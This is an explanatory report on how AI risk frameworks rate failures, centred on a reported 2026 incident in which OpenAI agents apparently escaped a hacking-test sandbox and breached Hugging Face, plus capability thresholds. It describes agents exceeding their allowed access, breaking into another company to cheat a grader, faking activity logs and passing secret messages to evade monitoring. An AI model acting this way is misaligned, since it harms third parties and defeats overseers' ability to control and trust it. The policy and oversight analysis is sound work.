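# How AI risk frameworks rate the severity of the same failures

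## What a severity rating is and what the main schemes rate

Governments, standards bodies, AI companies and researchers all rate how serious AI failures are, mostly to decide what, if anything, someone must do next, such as file a report, add a safeguard or fix a bug. They often disagree about the same failure. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents (programs that plan and act with little supervision) had escaped from an internal test and broken into another company, Hugging Face. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI calls it "the most severe activity of this kind" that it has found in its models. But Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a California emergency official, told a hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, the state's law on the most capable AI models.

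OpenAI and Snow can both be right, because OpenAI was comparing the breach with other things its own models had done, while Snow was checking it against a short list of events that companies must report. It helps to know what each rating measures before comparing them.

### Severity, likelihood and risk

Severity is how bad a harm would be if it happened, likelihood is how probable the harm is, and risk combines the two. For example, a meteorite landing on a city would be extremely severe but is extremely unlikely.

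The European Commission's *Article 3*, the online text of the definitions in the EU AI Act, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of guidance from the US standards agency, uses nearly the same wording. Neither text gives a formula for combining the two. The obvious one is multiplication, which works well when all the harm is measured in the same unit. A 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million costs $10,000 a year on average, and a 50% chance of losing $1,000 costs $500, so the first risk is twenty times the second.

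AI harms can rarely all be measured in the same unit, and their probabilities are usually guesses. NIST lists several reasons AI risk is hard to measure: experts have not agreed on reliable methods, laboratory results may not hold in real use, and measurements taken early in a system's life may differ from later ones. NIST also cautions that failing to measure a risk doesn't show that it is high or low.

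Once a harm has happened, raters no longer need to estimate its likelihood, only its severity. A near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, is harder to rate. Its actual severity is zero, so raters have to judge how bad the harm would have been and how close it came to happening.

### A use, a capability, an event or a flaw

The EU AI Act mainly rates uses. *Risk, Reasonableness, and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* sets out four tiers based on what a system is for: prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk and minimal-risk. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk. Spam filters, product suggestions and customer service chatbots face minimal rules or none, according to *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The tier is settled before anything goes wrong, because it depends on the system's "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the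 purpose the provider gives in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, instead rate capabilities, meaning what a model can do regardless of who uses it or why. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's safety framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk. This is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer's policy calls for stronger protection. A model can cross it on test results alone, before it has any customers.

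An event is something that happened, such as a delivery robot knocking down a cyclist and breaking her hip. A severity rating of that collision describes her injury, not delivery robots in general.

A flaw is a weakness in software that an attacker could exploit. One example is a flaw that lets hidden text in an email make an AI assistant send its owner's files to a stranger. Security teams give such a flaw a vulnerability score, usually from 0 to 10, and the score may be very high even before anyone has stolen a file.

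A system's risk tier often doesn't match the severity of a particular failure. If the software that ranks job applicants goes down for an hour on a Sunday and loses nothing, the outage is trivial, but the system is still high-risk. A spam filter is in the bottom tier, but a patient could die untreated if it blocked a laboratory's urgent message to a doctor. No authority has ruled on a case like this, but on the published text it appears to be a "serious incident", the Act's term for an event that leads to one of four listed kinds of harm. The definition covers any AI system and includes deaths to which the system led only indirectly. However, Article 73 of the Act requires only providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, so the spam filter's maker would not have to report the death under that article.

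A use tier is a judgement, made in advance, about the risk of a whole class of systems. It does not rate the severity of any particular failure, so the two can differ without contradiction. Lorry drivers, for example, face stricter licensing requirements than cyclists, even though nearly all lorry trips end without incident and cyclists occasionally kill pedestrians.

### Who wrote the schemes and whom they bind

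- The EU AI Act is binding law for companies that supply or use AI in the European Union, and it rates uses by tier, events as serious incidents, and also capabilities, through its rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk".
- California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are state laws for frontier developers, and they rate events, with one shared definition of the "critical safety incident" that a developer must report, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.
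- NIST's own slides, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, describe its framework as a "voluntary resource", and it contains no ratings of particular systems, because NIST leaves each organisation to rate the risks of its own.
- Frontier developers write their own safety policies, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which rate capabilities and which began as voluntary promises, though SB 53 now obliges large developers to publish such a framework and stick to it.
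- Medical device classes, which legislators and regulators in the US and the EU set and which bind manufacturers, rate a device by its intended use and by what it could do to a patient.
- The harm scale of the MIT AI Incident Tracker, a research project, binds nobody and rates events, on five levels from negligible to catastrophic, for each of ten kinds of harm.
- The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, from an international association of security teams called FIRST, is a voluntary standard that rates flaws.
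- The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, published non-binding definitions in 2024 that rate events, including events that only came close to harm.

### What a level does

A severity level matters because it determines what people must do. In the US, most medical devices in the highest-risk class need approval from the Food and Drug Administration before they can be sold. An AI model that crosses a capability threshold needs more safeguards. A company should patch security flaws with high vulnerability scores before those with lower scores.

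Reporting deadlines seem to follow urgency at least as much as severity. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares them. Article 73 of the EU AI Act gives a provider 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death, and 15 days to report other serious incidents. The shorter deadline for infrastructure probably doesn't mean that a power grid failure is rated as worse than a death. A failed grid may need a public response within hours, whereas investigators can still examine a death a week later. SB 53 similarly allows 15 days for an ordinary critical safety incident but only 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

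The people who write a scheme set its thresholds to suit the duty they have in mind, and they can set them badly. Arnold and Llerena note that three of the four categories of critical safety incident in the three state laws require actual harm. One of these requires more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. They think this threshold is far too high for a report that may contain little more than a date and a short summary. In their view, a duty that requires little work should cover many events, and lawmakers should keep the narrow categories for more demanding duties.

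A spokesperson for the state's emergency office, however, told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require a report every time an AI company is involved in a security breach. That is partly fair, since an office that receives a report of every minor break-in may miss the important one. But *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks to inform later policy, and given that purpose, Arnold and Llerena have the stronger argument. If officials receive reports only of mass casualties, they learn only what they would have read in the news anyway. Either way, an event below the threshold doesn't have to be reported, but it may still be serious.

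### The OECD's definitions

The OECD's definitions are a simpler case because hardly any duties depend on them. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) draws on a survey of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. It first distinguishes harm that happened from harm that only could have happened.

An AI incident, on their draft definition, is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four harms:

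- injury or other harm to people's health, including mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident, and near misses count as hazards. The levels rise with the severity of the harm.

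| How bad the harm is | It happened | It plausibly could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four harms | AI incident | AI hazard |
| A death, or a serious form of any of the four (for infrastructure, also irreversible) | Serious AI incident | Serious AI hazard |
| Disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope | AI disaster | Serious AI hazard |

The levels in the table are nested, so every disaster is also a serious incident, and every serious incident is also an incident. Whether an incident is a disaster depends on the victims as well as the harm. A power failure that a large country could cope with might be a disaster on a small island.

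The word "serious" is the weak point because it separates the first two levels, and the OECD gives no test for it apart from death. Perset and Aranda write that the judgment is highly dependent on context and that each jurisdiction may make it differently. They deliberately allowed this because they wanted definitions that many countries could adopt, but two governments that accept the same text can still classify the same event differently.

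The OECD also describes its definition of a serious incident as aligned with the one in the EU AI Act. The two nearly match, but they differ on rights. The OECD definition requires a "serious" violation, while the Act's covers infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, without requiring that the infringement be serious. On the wording alone, a small breach of those obligations would be an ordinary incident under the OECD definition and a serious incident under the Act.

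People who build severity scales sometimes confuse whether harm happened with how bad it is. An annex to the OECD paper lists eleven dimensions of harm, including severity, reversibility, geographic scale and whether the harm has materialised. But one of its sample severity scales runs from hazard through incident, serious incident and accident to catastrophe, as though a hazard were always milder than an incident. Suppose an AI system comes within seconds of shutting down a hospital's power, and a chatbot tells a lie that damages one person's reputation. On this scale, the lie ranks higher because it is an incident and the hospital case is only a hazard, but few people would call the lie worse.

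*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), a framework from a research centre at Georgetown University, separates harm that occurred from harm that had a reasonable probability of occurring, and uses "near-miss" only for cases where the harm was imminent. Hoffmann and Frase left severity to a future version and planned to record spread separately from it. That separation matters for cumulative harm, which is small in each instance but large when added up over many people or events. The OECD covers cumulative harm more briefly, by letting a "series of events" count, so that many small incidents can together make a serious one.

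### Order without distance

Nearly all of these levels form an ordinal scale, which gives their order but not the distance between them. For example, chilli symbols on a menu show that a three-chilli dish is hotter than a one-chilli dish, but not that it is three times as hot, or that the step from one chilli to two is as big as the step from two to three. Ratings on such a scale also can't be meaningfully added.

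This matters because people do arithmetic with such levels. A common way to rate risk is to score severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 billion and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening this year, while a minor problem would cost $100 and is certain to happen. The catastrophe scores 5 × 1 = 5 and the minor problem scores 1 × 5 = 5, but the expected losses are $100,000 and $100. The scores hide this thousandfold difference because the numbers from 1 to 5 only show the order of the levels, not how far apart they are.

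A flaw with a vulnerability score of 8 is not twice as bad, in any useful sense, as one that scores 4, although the decimal point makes these scores look more exact.

Schemes may also use the same word to rate different things. In the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, "high" covers flaws that score from 7.0 to 8.9, and "critical" covers those that score higher. In OpenAI's framework, "high" and "critical" are levels of ability in a model, with "critical" the higher of the two. In the EU AI Act, "high-risk" describes what a system is for, and the only tier above it is for uses that are banned outright.

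## An AI agent leaves its test environment and breaks into another company

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for developers. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of their hacking skills got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers. The breach injured nobody, but no human had told the models to attack another company. California, New York, Illinois and the EU have laws that require AI companies to report serious failures, and whether this breach was serious enough to report depends on the law and how it is interpreted.

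### What happened

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out attacks, because it wanted to see their full ability. It ran the models in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, with no direct internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents used flaws in a shared internal service to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face using leaked credentials and more software flaws.

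The main dates, all in 2026, are these:

- On May 26, agents in an earlier training run reached the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team noticed some activity of this kind in late May.
- On July 5, after agents had overloaded an internal service and caused an outage, OpenAI's security team opened an incident. It closed one route the agents had used, and the tests later resumed.
- From July 10 to 12, agents broke into Hugging Face and spread through its servers.
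- On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose model was behind it.
- On July 19, an OpenAI security alert flagged unusual activity. OpenAI connected it to Hugging Face on July 20 and said so publicly on July 21.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using AI to sort through its security alerts, days before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 events in the attacker's log. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found the hidden message board where they traded information, and that 700 joined the attack.

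The agents gained administrator-level access to several groups of servers, read a limited set of internal datasets and took credentials for Hugging Face's services. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines and replace the credentials, but it found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. On July 16 it was still checking whether the agents had reached customer data. When OpenAI (2026) first admitted its part in the breach, it said the agents had also got into four accounts on other companies' services, and it called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident".

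The attack didn't help the agents with the test. Most of them already had an answer that would have passed, but their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the grader to check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this.

### California's four categories

SB 53 lists four categories of critical safety incident, and a developer must report an event that fits any of them. The table paraphrases the law's text from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial online copy. The right-hand column applies that text to the breach and is not an official ruling.

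| Category | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) without permission, and death or bodily injury results | No injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes true: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | The right kind of event, but far too little harm |
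| Developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Two of the kinds of incident in the catastrophic-risk category describe this breach well: a cyberattack that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. So the breach falls outside the category only because it is too small.

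The size requirements are not very consistent. If a model escaped its developer's control and broke one person's wrist, the developer would have to report it, because the loss-of-control category has no minimum number of victims. If the model instead caused $900 million in damage and hurt nobody, neither that category nor the catastrophic-risk category would apply.

That leaves deception, the only category that requires no actual harm. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the law's text excludes only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking. KQED also notes that OpenAI had told the models to hack but not to leave the test environment, so the test's purpose doesn't excuse the break-in at another company.

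For the deception category to apply, the models must also have deceived OpenAI in a way that demonstrates more catastrophic risk. Some evidence supports both conditions. Mission Local, citing an investigation by the research nonprofit METR, reports that agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI calls the breach a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. But the agents were only trying to cheat on a test, which is far from causing 50 deaths.

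I think a developer reading the deception category cautiously would have reported the breach. Jonathan Snow, the state official who said it "did not meet the threshold", may have had good reasons for disagreeing, but Mission Local reports only his conclusion. He was also speaking on August 10, more than two weeks before OpenAI and METR published their detailed findings.

A report to the state would have added little in this case. It would have been due by August 4, 15 days after OpenAI connected its models to the attack, and OpenAI had already made the incident public by then. Such reports are short, and SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. The reporting requirement matters more when a company would rather keep quiet, and KQED points out that neither state nor federal officials know how often that happens.

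California has other ways of finding out. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries, by default every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Attorney General Rob Bonta has also announced an investigation of the breach. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. The governor vetoed that bill in 2024. OpenAI opposed it but has since called for strengthening SB 53.

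### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Neither was in effect in July. Both take effect on January 1, 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that some of the Illinois duties start a year later.

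They would probably have made no difference to whether OpenAI had to report. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, describes the three states' definitions of catastrophic risk as virtually identical, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The three laws also define a critical safety incident the same way. The breach would not have met the injury or damage thresholds in any of the three states, and the argument about deception would have been the same.

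Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, call the differences between the two states' laws "minor but meaningful". One difference is the reporting deadline. New York's is 72 hours, according to FoxxeLabs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark*, as is Illinois's, while California's is 15 days. Under the 72-hour deadline, OpenAI would have had until July 23.

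Illinois also requires an independent auditor to check every year whether a large developer is complying with the law. This could matter more than the deadline, because developers decide for themselves whether an event is reportable, and California and New York do not require an outside auditor to review that decision.

### The EU's definition

The EU AI Act doesn't require 50 victims or $1 billion. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, quotes its four kinds of serious incident and notes that many of the terms are vague or undefined. The Act covers an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

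- "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health", which did not happen here;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, which is unlikely to apply, because Hugging Face is not a power grid or a hospital and was able to rebuild its machines;
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, which might apply if the agents exposed personal data;
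- serious harm to property or the environment, which fits best.

OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry in its online monitor of AI incidents, calls the breach "a direct harm to property and organizational assets". This is weak support, because an AI system wrote the summary and the OECD warns that the monitor's contents are not its official views. The entry also does not establish whether the harm was serious. Stolen credentials and several days of emergency work do harm a company, but the Act sets no numerical threshold for serious harm.

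### Whether OpenAI had to tell the EU

The EU AI Act has two reporting routes. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, which do not include a research model taking a hacking test. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the Article 55 duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

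Article 55 sets no deadline in days, but the Code of Practice does. Developers can follow this voluntary code to show that they meet the Act's requirements, and OpenAI signed it in 2025. It allows 2 days for a first report of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. The 5-day category matters here because the Act's own definition doesn't mention cybersecurity.

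OpenAI notified the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, argues that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

Others doubt that the Act applied even this time. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute its scope, and *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) asks whether it covers models that escape from testing. This is probably because the Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the internal research model that did most of the damage.

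That objection is weaker here because GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently a commercial model, also took part. Its agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied the private test data into a public dataset. Because that model was involved and the code includes a 5-day category, OpenAI probably did have to report. If the unreleased model had acted alone, a duty to report would have been much harder to establish, even though Hugging Face would have suffered nearly the same harm.

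OpenAI also had little to lose by reporting. Its part in the breach was public by July 21, and Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that under the code a report is "not an admission of wrongdoing". Fines for breaking the rules on general-purpose models can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. (Hennis took OpenAI's report to be about a different incident, in which its agents used a German website as a message board, but the point about the code still holds.)

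OpenAI has been less forthcoming about two other incidents. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the company filed no report about the German website or about agents that targeted RubyGems, an online software library, in May. Independent researchers said those agents had looked for a security flaw to exploit. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest of the researchers' claims. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly, since the Hugging Face breach seems to be the worst of the three.

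The AI Office has not ruled on any of this. It gained its enforcement powers only in August, after the breach. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office has since sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The request to Anthropic concerns a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

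### What the deadlines measure

| Rule | Time allowed for a first report |
|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" of EU law that protects individuals; 10 days for a death; 15 days for the rest |
| EU, Code of Practice | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for the rest |
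| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The Code of Practice deadlines, like those in SB 53 and Article 73 of the EU AI Act, seem to follow urgency more than severity. The code sets a shorter deadline for reporting a hack of a company than for reporting a person's death, so if shorter deadlines meant worse events, the hack would rank as worse. Article 73 does, however, state that the reporting period "shall take account of the severity" of the incident.

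A hack is urgent because intruders may still be inside the company's systems and other companies may have the same flaw, so a warning on the fifth day can still prevent harm.

Article 73 does reflect severity in how much evidence triggers a report. Providers normally have to report once they have established a link between their system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. After a death, they have to report as soon as they suspect a link, although the deadline is later than for a failed power grid. The deadlines are outer limits, since the report is due "immediately" in every case.

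Article 73 probably does not bind anyone yet. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but *The National Law Review* reported in July that an amendment to the Act had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The Act also required the European Commission to issue guidance on the article by August 2, 2025, but the Commission published only a draft that September and took comments until November 7. It is unclear whether a final version has followed.

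### Near misses

The first aim of incident reporting in the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is to create an "early warning system" that lets authorities spot dangerous patterns. A definition that counts only harm that has already happened makes this hard to achieve.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, proposes to fix this by making companies report near misses too. GovAI notes that the public has learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies' own disclosures, the companies that AI agents broke into and government evaluators. Because several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, GovAI concludes that those laws have important gaps. It also wants the laws to cover incidents during training, testing and internal use, which is where the Hugging Face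 breach began.

The breach harmed Hugging Face. It was a near miss only by the standard of SB 53's catastrophic-risk category, because the same kind of attack on a hospital network might have killed people. The clearer near misses came earlier. Agents reached the internet without permission on May 26, more than six weeks before the attack, and an OpenAI team saw signs of this at the time. The people who led the response to the July 4 outage did not know about the message board or its importance, and the tests resumed.

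A duty to report near misses might have changed that. The main reason is that someone at OpenAI would have had to write down what the agents had done, find out how they had done it and sign the explanation, not that a regulator would have stepped in. By early July, OpenAI had many of the facts it needed, but they were spread among different people.

One objection is again the volume of reports, since models under test try forbidden things all the time. Companies might also stop looking for near misses if finding one meant more paperwork and bad publicity. GovAI would partly address both problems by requiring independent investigations only for sufficiently serious cases and by trying out "safe harbor" arrangements, which give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.

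A narrower reporting trigger would also help. Lawmakers could require a report only when an agent gets out of a sandbox or uses credentials that nobody gave it, and let companies keep their own records of failed attempts. Hennis notes that the Act never mentions near misses, but that developers who sign the Code of Practice agree to consider them when identifying risks and deciding whether to reassess their safety frameworks. OpenAI has signed the code, but the code doesn't require it to disclose its near misses.

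## A model is found to be dangerous before anyone is harmed

Frontier developers test their models for dangerous abilities, and the results can be worrying before a model hurts anyone. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models had, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone make a biological weapon. On August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It published this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

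The two companies could rate and restrict these models because their own policies contain capability thresholds. Most incident-reporting rules apply only once someone has suffered harm.

### How OpenAI rates a model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out roughly these steps:

1. OpenAI writes a threat model, which is an account of how an AI model could lead to severe harm. In biology, one threat is a terrorist with basic technical training who could not make a known pathogen without help.
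2. It sets a capability threshold at the point where a model would make that threat meaningfully worse. A model is "High" in biology if it gives such a novice real help, beyond the tools available in 2021, in creating a known biological or chemical threat.
3. It tests the model. Testers use a version that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker might get past the refusals. For biological weapons they cover five stages, from the first idea to release. OpenAI treats the result as the least the model can do, since better tools may bring out more.
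4. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and recommends what to do. Senior management makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.
5. OpenAI adds safeguards. A High model needs them before release. A model at Critical, the higher level, also needs them while the company is still developing it.

OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. It uses this definition to decide which dangers belong in its framework. For those dangers, a model rated High makes an existing kind of attack easier or more common, while a model rated Critical could make an unprecedented kind of attack possible.

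For hacking, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" (fairly well defended) targets, or automate the discovery and use of practically useful flaws. It is Critical if it can do either of the following without human help:

- find and exploit zero-days, which are flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about, "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems;
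- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when its only instruction is a general goal.

### Why developers can't rule it out

Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in its biological testing. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high, because answering questions about a pathogen is much easier than growing one. A large laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

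Anthropic has the same trouble with its threshold for automating AI research. In February, the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that the judgment was more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

When these companies can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, they have generally acted as though it has. This is sensible because unnecessary safeguards take a company some time and annoy some of its users, whereas missing safeguards could contribute to an epidemic. But outsiders can then learn little from the rating about how dangerous the model is, because "cannot rule out" could describe a model with a 5% chance of having crossed the threshold or one with a 95% chance.

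OpenAI decided Astra's rating in under four weeks. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, rates the model Critical, the first to get that rating. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent ones in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Chrome. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two zero-days, which are previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also built an attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

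Hacking is easier to test than weapon-making. Testers can attack a computer they own and see whether the attack works, but nobody can safely let a novice try to make and release a pathogen. OpenAI still had to use some judgment, because the zero-day criterion for Critical requires success against "many" critical systems, and the expert tests it describes involved one browser and one operating system.

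### What happened at Critical

The Preparedness Framework tells OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In practice, OpenAI halted some of the work:

- After the Hugging Face breach, it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's.
- On August 7, it announced a pause on internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security rules.
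- On August 18, many Astra and hacking-related research projects were still on hold, as was the largest planned training run, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).
- On August 28, it restarted the large training run.
- On September 1, it rated Astra Critical.
- On September 3, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

The large run restarted four days before the formal rating, and the model was released to the public two days after the rating. OpenAI had been strengthening its safeguards for weeks, so this timing doesn't prove that it broke its policy. In a test of attempts to trick models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

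But it is hard to say what would have counted as breaking the policy. OpenAI writes the standard, tests its own safeguards and decides whether they pass. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls the condition for ending a halt "completely circular". This is slightly overstated, since the framework also requires the safeguards to reduce the risk sufficiently during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly calls the standard for High "super vague".

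OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it, but the company rated Astra in September using the 2025 wording of the threshold.

### Were the Hugging Face models already Critical?

The models involved in the Hugging Face breach were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rates High, and a more capable research model. Astra was not involved. In July, several outside experts thought the breach had already shown Critical ability.

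*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) quotes three experts. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said it "looks awfully like" the internal model met the criteria. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the threshold covered it, because the agents had worked alone over a weekend and combined several zero-days. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the breach didn't count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold works. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating, but a spokesperson promised a technical report after a review.

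If Astra is the first model OpenAI has designated Critical, as its later statements imply, then the research model was not designated Critical. Neither the August statement nor the September one explains why it wasn't.

Johnson himself pointed out a weakness in the case for Critical, which is that "of all severity levels" might require a more serious flaw than the agents used, such as one that gives control of the core of an operating system. But a model needs to meet only one of the two tests, and the critics have a better argument under the test about new kinds of attack. The agents had a general goal, to pass an exam, and they planned and carried out an attack on another company without human direction. Whether this meets the test depends on whether Hugging Face was "hardened" and whether the attack was "novel", and the threshold defines neither word. The agents relied partly on leaked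 credentials, which is an old method, and an automated attack on a fairly well defended company is close to the definition of High.

The breach alone therefore doesn't establish that the research model was Critical. But three weeks later OpenAI was applying a more cautious standard to Astra by asking whether it could rule Critical out. By that standard, OpenAI should have treated the research model as Critical in July unless it had test results that showed otherwise. Publishing any such results would have answered Wildeford.

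OpenAI and its critics had already argued about the framework in February. A model rated High in hacking needs safeguards, including protection against its misbehaviour when the company uses it widely in-house. Critics said OpenAI had skipped this protection for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model to get that rating. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. In the framework, that condition appears in the description of the risk but not in the list of required safeguards, so both readings are possible. As Johnson noted, the same defence would be much harder to use for agents that had just worked alone for days.

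### Anthropic's and Google's policies

Many other companies have such policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 of these policies and finds that 8 include conditions for halting development.

Anthropic's policy used to be among the strictest. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and Claude Opus 4 got the ASL-3 safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause if a model was about to reach the next level of ability and the matching safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

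Version 3, from February 2026, changed this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in effect from July, uses ASLs to describe only the safeguards that Anthropic already has. For future abilities, Anthropic lists what it plans to do by itself and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it doesn't promise to do on its own. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. It still promises to delay development in some situations, for example if it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model and can't make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

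Anthropic says it made the change because its tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold, governments have done little, and a company probably can't reach the highest levels of security without government help. It also argues that a careful developer that stops alone lets the least careful ones set the pace. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the update, responds that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if its competitors didn't make similar ones. That describes the old text fairly, but a rating now has weaker consequences. When a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic used to have to stop until the safeguards were ready, whereas now it mostly has to explain why it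 is going ahead.

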